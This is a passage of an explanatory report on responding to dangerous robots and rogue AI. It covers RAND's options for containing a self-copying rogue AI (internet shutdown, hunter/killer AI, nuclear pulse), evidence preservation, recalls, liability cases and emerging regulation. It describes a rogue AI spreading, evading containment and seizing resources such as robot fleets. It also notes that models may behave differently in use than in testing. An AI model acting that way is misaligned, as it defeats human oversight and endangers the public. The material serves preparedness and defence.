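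Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for a first strike and fire back. Warning them could reduce this danger, but they would have to believe that the United States was attacking an AI and not them, even as the pulse destroyed their own infrastructure. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. The risk of nuclear retaliation alone justifies that conclusion in almost any situation short of certain extinction.

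### Shutting down the internet

Closing the internet could stop a rogue AI from making new copies of itself and coordinating those it already has. Vermeer considers three places to interrupt it:

| What to interrupt | Intended effect | Why some traffic would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Data cannot find its way from one network to another | The AI might set up routes through smaller networks |
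| The domain name system | Website names no longer lead to the right computers | Numerical addresses still work |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | The fastest physical connections disappear | Private cables and satellites remain |

The United States would need nearly all the largest network companies to cooperate in order to stop routing, and many of them are abroad. It would have a better chance of disabling the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

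Even if all 12 organisations switched off their servers, other computers would keep using stored copies of the addresses, and most lookups would probably fail only after about a day. An AI could store the numerical addresses in advance and do without the names, so this method might cut off far more people than copies of the AI.

Physically disconnecting networks is harder to get around, but it is also much more difficult to do. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. Some traffic would still get through, and an AI may need much less capacity to send short commands to robots than people need for ordinary internet use. Copying itself to new computers would take far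 more data, so a slow internet might hinder the AI's spread without preventing an attack already under way.

Shutting down the internet would leave existing copies running wherever they had power, and people would have to coordinate finding and removing them without it. Banks, hospitals, traffic control and industrial plants would also lose services they rely on. A regional disconnection that engineers had tested in advance would be more useful, because a country could isolate an infected area and keep the rest working.

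### AI that attacks the rogue AI

The remaining option is to release software that spreads to the same computers as the rogue AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. It would have to change itself quickly enough to avoid being deleted. A built-in stop command would let people remove it afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover the command and use it.

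A more selective version, the hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This could spare hospitals and power stations if it identified the copies correctly. The main difficulty is control, because a hunter that needs permission to act may be too slow, while one that acts freely could become a second rogue AI. It would have a considerable advantage in computing power, since governments and companies could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal capacity from scattered machines.

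Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. Nobody has shown that such an AI could defeat a capable opponent and remain under control. Deleting the AI from a moving robot could also be as dangerous as suddenly cutting its power, unless separate safety controls took over.

He suggests that the methods might work better together, with specialised AI going first, an internet shutdown limiting the rogue AI's spread, and the nuclear pulse used only if all else fails. The specialised AI also needs the internet to reach its targets, so closing the networks too early would protect any copies of the rogue AI it has not yet found. If authorities wait too long, the rogue AI can keep spreading.

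Advance agreements would give countries options that Vermeer excluded by assuming that one country acts alone and in a hurry. Each government could cut power to infected data centres on its territory, isolate its networks and order its companies to stop their robots. Dozens of local shutdowns would take longer to arrange than a single global strike, but each could be tested beforehand, and a mistake in one would not cut power to a whole continent.

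## Securing evidence, recalling products and assigning liability

The records that show why a robot hurt someone can disappear within minutes, sometimes because the robot's software routinely deletes them. Investigators need those records to decide whether other robots of the same model must be stopped, and courts need them to decide who pays.

### What to do with a stopped robot

1. Make it safe. Keep people back, leave the emergency stop engaged and support any limb that could fall. Unless someone is trapped, photograph the robot before moving it.
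2. Cut its connections. An intruder could use them to delete records, and an automatic update could overwrite them. A shielded bag or room blocks radio signals, but secure the robot first, because losing its link may make it move.
3. Remove the power, since a running robot can write new records over old ones. This also erases anything held only in working memory, so a specialist should copy that first if the robot is no longer dangerous.
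4. Copy the storage without starting the robot. Then seal the original and list everyone who handles it.
5. Tell the maker, the operator and any cloud service in writing to suspend routine deletion. The request should cover remote commands, camera footage and the software version. For a robot that an AI model directs, it should also cover the model's instructions and plans.
6. Notify the authorities.

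Cloud records seldom replace those stored on the robot. Unitree's G1 reports its status only every five minutes, so these reports can miss a kick, which takes less than a second.

The law sets deadlines for reporting some incidents. American employers must report a worker's death to OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, within 8 hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours. Driverless-car companies have five days to report a serious crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

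### The crash data Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S drove off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car automatically sent Tesla a record of what its cameras had detected. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer later testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the server copy.

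About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. The technician testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the record, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could start a software update and overwrite the record.

In 2024 the victims' lawyers recovered the computers from the police, and a hacker they had hired found the record on a forensic copy within minutes. Tesla then said it had the data on its own servers after all. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it.

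The police had kept the hardware for five years, and without it the victims might never have proved what the cameras recorded. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today, so victims will depend more on courts to make companies hand over records. In another fatal Tesla crash case, a Florida judge recommended an adverse jury instruction and attorney fees because Tesla had violated its duty to disclose evidence (Minsky (2026), in *Fla. Judge Backs Sanctions Against Tesla In Fatal Crash Suit*). Such an instruction typically lets jurors assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it.

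### Stopping and recalling similar machines

The operator should stop at least the robots that share the suspected cause. After a battery fire, that means robots with batteries from the same batch. After an unexplained attack, it may mean every robot with the same software, starting with those closest to people.

| Machine | Who can act in the United States | Who can act in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
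| Driverless car | NHTSA can order a recall | National vehicle-approval authorities, or the European Commission |
| Humanoid sold to consumers | The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall after a hearing, or ask a court in an emergency | National market-surveillance authorities |
| Industrial robot | No agency has a general recall power; OSHA can act against the employer | National market-surveillance authorities |
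| Drone | The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a model | National market-surveillance authorities for most small drones |

Recalls are fastest when the maker cooperates. A carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, and a maker of consumer products has 24 hours to report a substantial hazard. Forcing a company to recall a product takes much longer. The Consumer Product Safety Commission began a case against Amazon over hazardous products in July 2021 and issued its final order in January 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars 28 months later.

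The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in force for consumer products since 13 December 2024, strengthened recall procedures and enforcement, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape*. Before ordering a measure, an authority normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond, but it can act immediately in an urgent case. Even an urgent order is slower than a stop command from the maker.

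Many recalls now consist of a software update, which can destroy evidence. The maker should keep a copy of the faulty version and leave the robot involved in the accident unrepaired until investigators have finished with it.

### Who may be liable, and why

| Who | Usual ground of liability |
|---|---|
| Maker | A defective product, or carelessness in designing, testing or warning |
| Software supplier | The same grounds, where the law treats software as a product |
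| Owner | Carelessness, such as skipping repairs or lending the robot to someone unfit to use it; an employer also answers for its employees |
| Operator | Careless or deliberate misuse |
| Intruder | Deliberate harm |

American law gives a person injured by a robot two main ways to hold its maker liable. Under negligence, the victim must show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, even a careful maker can be liable if the robot was defective and the defect caused the injury.

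Florida courts use two tests for defective design, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was unsafe without it. The second test brings strict liability close to negligence, because both depend on whether a better precaution was worth its cost.

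Victims of robot accidents at work often sue the manufacturer because workers' compensation laws generally prevent them or their families from suing the employer. On 25 January 1979, a robotic parts-retrieval system at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker. His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, arguing that the system lacked safety measures such as a warning sound. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

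### Benavides v. Tesla

The Key Largo crash led to the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The driver, McGee, had been going about 62 mph (100 km/h) while reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. This included $42.6 million in compensation, which was Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish conduct. McGee had already settled.

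The victims argued that the car should have had three more features: a restriction on where Autopilot could operate, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber, a business group that filed its brief jointly with an insurers' association, answers that these were not standard in 2019. It also says that automatic braking for such hazards could make a car stop for no reason and cause a collision behind it. The Chamber's case is fair for the braking system but weaker for the other two features, since General Motors had been selling a car with a driver-monitoring camera and a similar restriction since 2017.

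Both sides used the recovered data. The car detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at 116 feet (35 metres). At 62 mph it covered 170 feet in just under two seconds, so a warning when it detected the vehicle would have left McGee little time. Tesla said the data showed that an attentive driver could have reacted. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's automatic controls, so it is easy to understand why 67% of the blame did not fall on Tesla.

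Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The victims replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw the verdict out (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict shows that a jury can hold a maker partly responsible when a driver is reckless, but a higher court may still overturn it.

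### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853 extends strict liability to software, including AI systems and cloud services. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction to the text moved the cut-off by a day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though many summaries say "after 9 December". Older robots stay under the 1985 rules, but a later substantial modification or update could bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

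The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the definition of a defect now suits connected robots better. The relevant factors listed in Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) include a product's ability to keep learning, its connections to other products, its cybersecurity and the effect of its updates. A humanoid that accepts forged commands could therefore be defective even if its motors and sensors work properly.

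Makers also remain responsible for longer. A company usually has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its control. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this defence no longer applies if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within the maker's control. The maker keeps that control as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It is not liable for an owner's failure to install an update it supplied.

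Disclosure should help victims who cannot examine a robot's software. Once they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to produce relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. Reed Smith notes that the court can also require the company to make these records understandable, which matters when the evidence is millions of lines of sensor readings.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

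If a robot comes from outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the robot may be liable. Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. Only individuals can claim, so a shopping centre could not use the directive to recover the cost of a broken window. Victims have three years to claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

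The directive needs national laws to take effect, and many countries were slow to pass them. With fewer than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

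A victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company if the state hasn't implemented it. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The national laws will also differ. Finland will keep makers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, whereas Germany will generally excuse them. The German draft allows disclosure only after the victim has sued, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, so some people will have to sue before they know how strong their case is.

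Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that in 2025 the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, a companion law for harm that AI causes. This leaves claims against careless owners and operators to national law. In Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software as a product, but does not expect to finish its report until late 2027.

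### When a hijacking relieves the maker

In American law, a criminal's act can relieve a careless maker of liability for the harm if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the act. The maker remains liable if the risk of such an act is what made its conduct careless. A company that leaves its robots' wireless setup open to forged commands can hardly call a hijacking unforeseeable, especially after researchers have warned it, as they warned Unitree in 2025. But the maker has a strong defence if an intruder forces the operator at gunpoint to reveal a password.

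Under the EU directive, if a defect in the robot contributed to the harm, the maker owes the victim just as much even when a hijacker also contributed. The maker is not liable if the robot was as secure as people were entitled to expect and the hijacker got in anyway. The European rule makes it harder for makers to shift blame to a hijacker, whom the victim will probably never find.

### Dividing $1 million

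Suppose a hijacked robot causes $1 million in damage. A court assigns 60% of the fault to the maker for weak security, 30% to the operator for ignoring a warning, and 10% to an intruder nobody can trace.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. The table assumes that the maker and operator split the missing intruder's $100,000 in proportion to their own fault. The maker's part is

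600,000 + 100,000 × 60/90 = $666,667

| Rule | Maker pays | Operator pays | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several | $666,667 | $333,333 | $0 |
| Several, operator bankrupt | $600,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Joint and several, operator bankrupt | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

American states use both rules and many mixtures of them. Florida mostly uses several liability, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in *Benavides*. Some courts make an exception when a company failed to guard against the very crime that occurred, so this maker might owe the intruder's share even in a state with several liability. Under the EU directive, the victim could claim all the covered losses from the maker.

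Joint and several liability is usually the better rule when a robot is hijacked, because the maker, unlike a bystander, can insure against untraceable intruders and improve its security. The rule can still seem unfair to a company with a small share of the fault.

### When police destroy an innocent owner's robot

If police smash a hijacked G1 to protect shoppers, an owner who did nothing wrong loses the robot. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but federal courts have repeatedly refused to apply this to damage from police operations.

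Most of the cases concern buildings. In 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, fired tear gas into Amy Hadley's home in search of a suspect who had never been there, causing about $16,000 in damage. The same year, police in Los Angeles wrecked Carlos Pena's printing shop while pursuing a fugitive, which cost him about $60,000. Both owners lost in federal appeals courts. Times Leader's *State police powers don’t eclipse the Bill of Rights* explains that Hadley's court held that the compensation clause never applies to legitimate police action, while Pena's held that the police were not liable because the damage was necessary.

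The Supreme Court declined to hear either case on 19 October 2026. Two justices have expressed doubts about a broad police exception, in a case about cars Chicago seized over unpaid parking tickets. CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit* reports that Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, urged lower courts to define any exception narrowly and explain where it comes from.

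Owners who lose a federal claim can sometimes win compensation under their state's constitution. Vicki Baker lost her federal claim after police in McKinney, Texas, destroyed her home in 2020, but won about $60,000 plus interest under the Texas constitution. An appeals court upheld the award in May 2026 (Reason's *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026)). Hadley is pursuing a similar claim in Indiana, according to WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026). South Dakota's supreme court rejected such a claim in 2021, although that state's constitution covers property the government has "damaged" as well as taken. The Volokh Conspiracy's *South Dakota Supreme Court Rules Property Owners not Entitled to Compensation* (2021) criticises the ruling, noting that governments often have to compensate owners even when they act to protect public safety.

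The owner of the hijacked robot has a weaker claim than Baker, because the robot itself was the danger. If the police destroyed a shopkeeper's harmless robot by mistake, the shopkeeper's claim would be closer to Baker's. Either owner could also argue that the police acted unreasonably, for instance if the robot was already switched off.

The owner's other options for compensation are also limited. Baker's insurer refused to pay because the government had caused the damage, and a robot owner's policy may contain the same exclusion. Product liability law in both the United States and the EU generally does not cover damage to the defective product itself, so the owner would need a warranty or contract claim against the maker. If a private person broke the robot in justified self-defence, the owner could not recover from that person either.

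The public benefits when police stop a dangerous robot, so it is fairer for the public to compensate an innocent owner than to make that owner bear the whole loss. This reasoning does not apply to an owner who ignored a security update.

### Who can commit a crime with a robot

Someone who deliberately uses a robot to injure a person is as guilty as if they had used a knife. Someone who hijacks a robot can also be guilty of computer crimes, even if the robot never hurts anyone. Unintended harm is harder to prosecute, because prosecutors usually have to prove that someone knowingly took a serious risk or was far more careless than a person making an ordinary mistake.

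In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Criminal liability therefore fell on the employee in the car, although the company had designed the car's software and her job.

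Companies can also commit crimes after an accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It is easier to prove that a company lied about an accident than that it committed a crime in causing it, which is another reason to secure the records early.

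If a rogue AI injured someone, perhaps no one would be guilty of a crime. Its developers could be guilty if they had recklessly ignored signs of danger, but not merely for building it. A civil claim could still succeed, since strict liability does not require intention.

Punishing the robot would not fill that gap. A fine has no effect on a machine that owns no money, and nobody has shown that a robot can fear prison or deserve blame. Retraining it is a repair rather than a punishment, and a court can order its destruction without convicting it. Convicting the robot might give victims a public statement that they were wronged, but a judgment against the people responsible does that better. A conviction would also be dangerous if it let a company blame the robot and avoid paying.

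### Whether liability deters in time

A lawsuit cannot stop a robot that is already attacking someone. It can make companies build safer robots, but only if they expect to pay. Let *B* be the cost of a precaution and *H* the harm it would prevent. Let *q* be the probability that victims can prove their case and collect, *t* the years until payment and *r* the yearly return the company can earn on its money. If compensation equals the harm, the precaution saves the company money only when

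*B* < *qH*/(1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a precaution that would prevent $20 million in harm, and victims have a 60% chance of collecting. Without the precaution, the company expects to pay $12 million, so the precaution is worthwhile. But if payment comes seven years later and the company earns 10% a year, the same claims cost it only about $6.2 million in today's money. The company would then do better to skip the precaution, even though the harm to society would be twice what the company saved.

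A seven-year delay is realistic. Tesla was still appealing more than seven and a half years after the Key Largo crash, and the Williams family waited over four years for a verdict. Interest on the award reduces the defendant's advantage from delay, and punitive damages can outweigh it. But a start-up with $5 million in assets cannot pay a $100 million judgment, however long the case takes.

The Chamber of Commerce argues that huge damages awards will make companies abandon useful safety technology. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have a financial interest, and neither cites measurements of how robot makers behave. The lawyers' argument is stronger for cheap, well-understood precautions, such as checking who sent a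 command, while the Chamber's is stronger for features that prevent some accidents and cause others.

Liability can influence a company before any verdict, through its insurer, its investors or its own lawyers. Shareholders sued Tesla within weeks of the *Benavides* verdict. The EU's disclosure rules may affect a company's behaviour even earlier, because a company that expects a court to demand its safety records has a reason to keep good ones from the first sale. Liability doesn't deter an intruder who expects not to be traced. It is also too slow to deal with a robot that has a known dangerous fault, which needs to be recalled long before anyone can win a lawsuit.

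## Preparing before an incident

Adding a safety feature to a robot's design is cheaper than recalling 100,000 robots that lack it. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want governments to act while designs and standards are still easy to change. They warn that a single software update could one day be enough to put millions of robots under the control of an attacker who uses AI. Their framework is for lawmakers and manufacturers, so a city also needs its own plan for responding when a robot becomes dangerous.

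### RAND's three layers

The framework is a pyramid with safe design at the bottom. Software should lose functions gradually instead of failing all at once, and a person should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation. The middle layer, security, should keep intruders away from a robot's controls and prevent people from sabotaging its safety features or adding dangerous equipment. The top layer is law, which includes liability, standards and bans. Foreign makers might have to meet the same standards before selling robots in the United States.

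All three layers draw on a principle from cybersecurity called least functionality. A robot should have only the hardware and software its task requires, and regulators should ask makers to justify anything more before they add it. A hijacker can do little with a robot vacuum cleaner because it has no hands. A robot without enough computing power to run a large AI model is also less useful to an attacker, although a model on a distant server could still direct it by radio.

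The principle conflicts with the main reason for buying a humanoid, which is that one machine can do many jobs. A shop that followed it strictly might need separate robots to clean floors, stock shelves and carry parcels, and each would stand idle for much of the day.

### What each proposal would prevent

Some of RAND's proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The costs and evasions in the table are mostly inferences from how robots work, because RAND discusses these for bans in general but seldom for individual proposals.

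| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Main cost | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in robot controllers | Plans that nobody foresaw or allowed | Robots cope less well with unfamiliar tasks | A maker calls a general model a narrow one |
| No AGI that writes or installs controllers without human approval | An AI reprogramming robots | Slower development | Staff approve changes without checking them |
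| Limits on speed, movement and force | Injuries, whatever the cause | Slower work and lighter loads | The owner removes a limit set in software |
| Updates only by wire at authorised stations | Hijacking through updates, and glitches in mid-task | Urgent fixes wait until the robot docks | An intruder corrupts the update at its source |
| Status beacons | Collisions and needless alarm | Extra equipment and less privacy for owners | A hijacked robot sends a false status |
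| Keep-out signals around sensitive sites | Robots straying towards aircraft or oil tanks | Transmitters at sites, receivers on robots | The owner disconnects the receiver |
| No weapons on civilian robots | Armed attacks after misuse or hijacking | Small for most users | Someone adds a weapon after the sale |

Limits on force are the most worthwhile preparation because they help against every cause of danger. At 0.5 m/s, a 35 kg humanoid has about 4 joules of kinetic energy, a sixteenth of what it has at 2 m/s. People still need to keep their distance because the robot could fall on them. A speed limit set by a weak motor or a low gear is much harder to defeat than one set in software, because an intruder can change software remotely but needs physical access to change the motor or gears.

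A status beacon would broadcast a robot's location and state to nearby people, robots and authorised monitors. RAND suggests lights and sounds for warehouse robots, and similar signals might have prevented the alarm in Macau. But if the robot's main software controls the beacon, anyone who hijacks that software also controls the beacon. A light wired to the motor circuit would be more trustworthy, though it could show only whether the motors had power.

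The ban on weapons is the easiest to justify because few lawful owners would lose anything. RAND would forbid the production and sale of armed, general-purpose robots with AGI for any civilian use, even if armed forces may have them. But a robot with hands can pick up a kitchen knife, so the ban would reduce the danger from built-in guns much more than the danger from household objects.

Banning AGI from controllers is the most doubtful proposal, though the worry behind it is reasonable. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University found that popular AI models were unsafe for running general-purpose robots, according to The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren’t ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025). In place of AGI, RAND would use narrow AI specialised for navigation and particular tasks, which a more general model could help create.

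The industry is instead moving toward general-purpose robot models. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, describes how these models have upended researchers' earlier approach of developing a separate program for each skill, such as climbing stairs. A ban broad enough to cover them would stop much of the industry, while a ban on AGI alone would depend on a term whose meaning experts dispute. Regulators would do better to test how a controller behaves and require a separate safety circuit that can override it.

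### RAND's doubts about bans

Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans are desirable or feasible, except for the most sensitive combinations of robots and places. They find few measures, if any, that would restrict robots' capabilities without an economic loss. A hijacker would want the same mobility and dexterity that would let a robot care for an elderly person.

They therefore prefer rules that depend on the setting. A robot vacuum cleaner would face few rules in a home and more on a military base, and it would be banned from the Oval Office, where the labour it saved would not be worth the risk of spying. A permanent institution would have to make these judgements, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

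They also worry about enforcement. Criminals would ignore a ban, lawful makers could satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could not keep up with the number of robots. China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). If each inspection took two hours, inspecting 100,000 robots would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 118 inspectors at 1,700 hours each.

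Testing each model once would be far more practical. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports more than 400 Chinese humanoid models. At 100 hours per model, 24 inspectors could test them all in a year. These tests would miss changes that owners made later, so spot checks would still be necessary.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

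China had the most extensive programme for humanoids, but much of it was voluntary or unwritten. In June, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a platform that tracks humanoids from manufacture to recycling. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026) reports that each robot is to have a permanent 29-character code. Under the accompanying standard, sellers and users must ensure their robots are registered, and anyone replacing a key part needs authorisation and must retest the robot. The platform had assigned codes to over 28,000 robots by then. China made more than 40,000 in the first half of the year alone, so the register was probably far from complete.

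China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). The newspaper calls this limit a red line, but Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the designation GB/T, which China uses for recommended standards. A maker could therefore sell a faster robot unless another rule made the limit binding.

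Binding standards are further away. In its notice *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), MIIT proposed on 2 December to write nine of them and allowed objections from 3 to 9 December. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting will take up to 18 months, so it could run to mid-2028. The nine standards would cover subjects including mechanical safety and record-keeping.

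One of the nine, on ethics, would require robots to have a tamper-proof identifier and to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on. These requirements resemble RAND's beacon but would not show a passer-by whether the robot was working properly. It would also let users switch off a robot's "emotional mode" with one touch, which is different from stopping its motors.

American bills focus on where robots come from. The proposed American Security Robotics Act would bar federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from makers in countries such as China, according to Senator Cotton's office. Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears* reports that companies and consumers could still use them. ModernAction's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill to a committee in March 2026. It was still there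 in late April. An earlier bill, the Humanoid ROBOT Act of November 2025, would also cover federal contractors, according to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*.

The GUARD Act, introduced in June, would apply to the private market. According to *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (IANS, 2026), agencies would review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries, and bar those that posed unacceptable risks. Robots not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a separate bill in July to stop the military from using Chinese robots. The bill still needed the Senate's agreement and the president's signature. There is no clear evidence that any of these measures had become law by early December.

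A ban on Chinese robots could keep a hostile government from using a maker's servers to direct them. It would not prevent faults or misuse, and an American robot with the wireless flaw found in Unitree's machines would be just as easy to hijack. A ban could also be expensive. Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a supply chain for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost nearly three times as much without China. Global Times is Chinese state media and opposes the ban, but the estimate comes from an American bank.

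Some existing rules do more to help responders. California makes driverless-car companies answer an emergency line at all hours, and the EU's new machinery rules, which apply from January 2027, require certain remote and automatic stops. No government appears to have adopted RAND's proposed ban on AGI in robot controllers.

### Gaps in preparing for loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The definition covers AI with or without a body, but not a robot that has a broken sensor or obeys a criminal. But a responder rarely knows the cause at first, so better procedures for loss of control would help in those cases too.

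Researchers have found that governments and developers do not agree on which warning signs matter. Most detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in use than in testing. People can also modify open-source models without anyone monitoring the result. Robots share these problems, since an owner can install a different model and a robot that passes a laboratory test may meet situations the test did not cover. But bystanders can see a robot move, unlike an AI on a server, so they can report dangerous behaviour before anyone can explain it.

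The second gap is that there is no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and this applies to robots too. If one humanoid knocks over a shelf, its owner can handle it, but ten doing so across a city in the same hour could be the start of an attack. A dispatcher needs to know when to stop treating the calls as separate accidents.

Containment is easier for a single robot than for software, because the robot is in one place and its battery runs down. Containment becomes difficult again if the AI runs on a server and can direct other robots. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Those resources could include a fleet of robots.

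Somani and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory incident reports. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal frameworks in this area. The law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such reports can reveal a pattern, but they are too slow for an emergency such as a dangerous robot in a crowded street, which requires a phone call within seconds.

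### A one-page response plan for a city

This plan is the author's synthesis, for an American city, and no city is known to have tested it.

1. List the fleets. The emergency-management office records every operator with ten or more robots, including the models, numbers, usual locations and people who depend on them. Operators correct the list monthly. The office keeps a printed copy and restricts access, because an attacker would want it too.
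2. Get contacts that work at night. Each operator and maker provides a phone number answered at all hours by someone who can stop the machines, a second number on another network, and a way for each side to verify the other.
3. Give responders a stop card for each common model. It shows where the emergency stop is, how far back to stand, what the robot does when it loses power or its link, and how to free a trapped person.
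4. Name a decision-maker for each type of machine, with a deputy for every shift.
5. Set thresholds. If two robots of the same model endanger people within an hour and nobody knows why, ask the operator to pause that model across the city. If robots from different makers are involved, or one keeps moving after a verified stop command, alert state and federal authorities.
6. Prepare backup communications. Responders use police radio, and the emergency office has a satellite phone for reaching makers. If both fail, officers go to the fleet's depot, where staff can send the stop command locally.
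7. Hold a drill every three months, including one unannounced drill at night each year.

| Machine | Who decides | Target in a drill |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a public place | Senior police officer at the scene | Stopped within 2 minutes of the officer's arrival |
| One driverless car | Police supervisor requests the stop; the company's duty manager orders it | Stopped safely within 2 minutes of the call |
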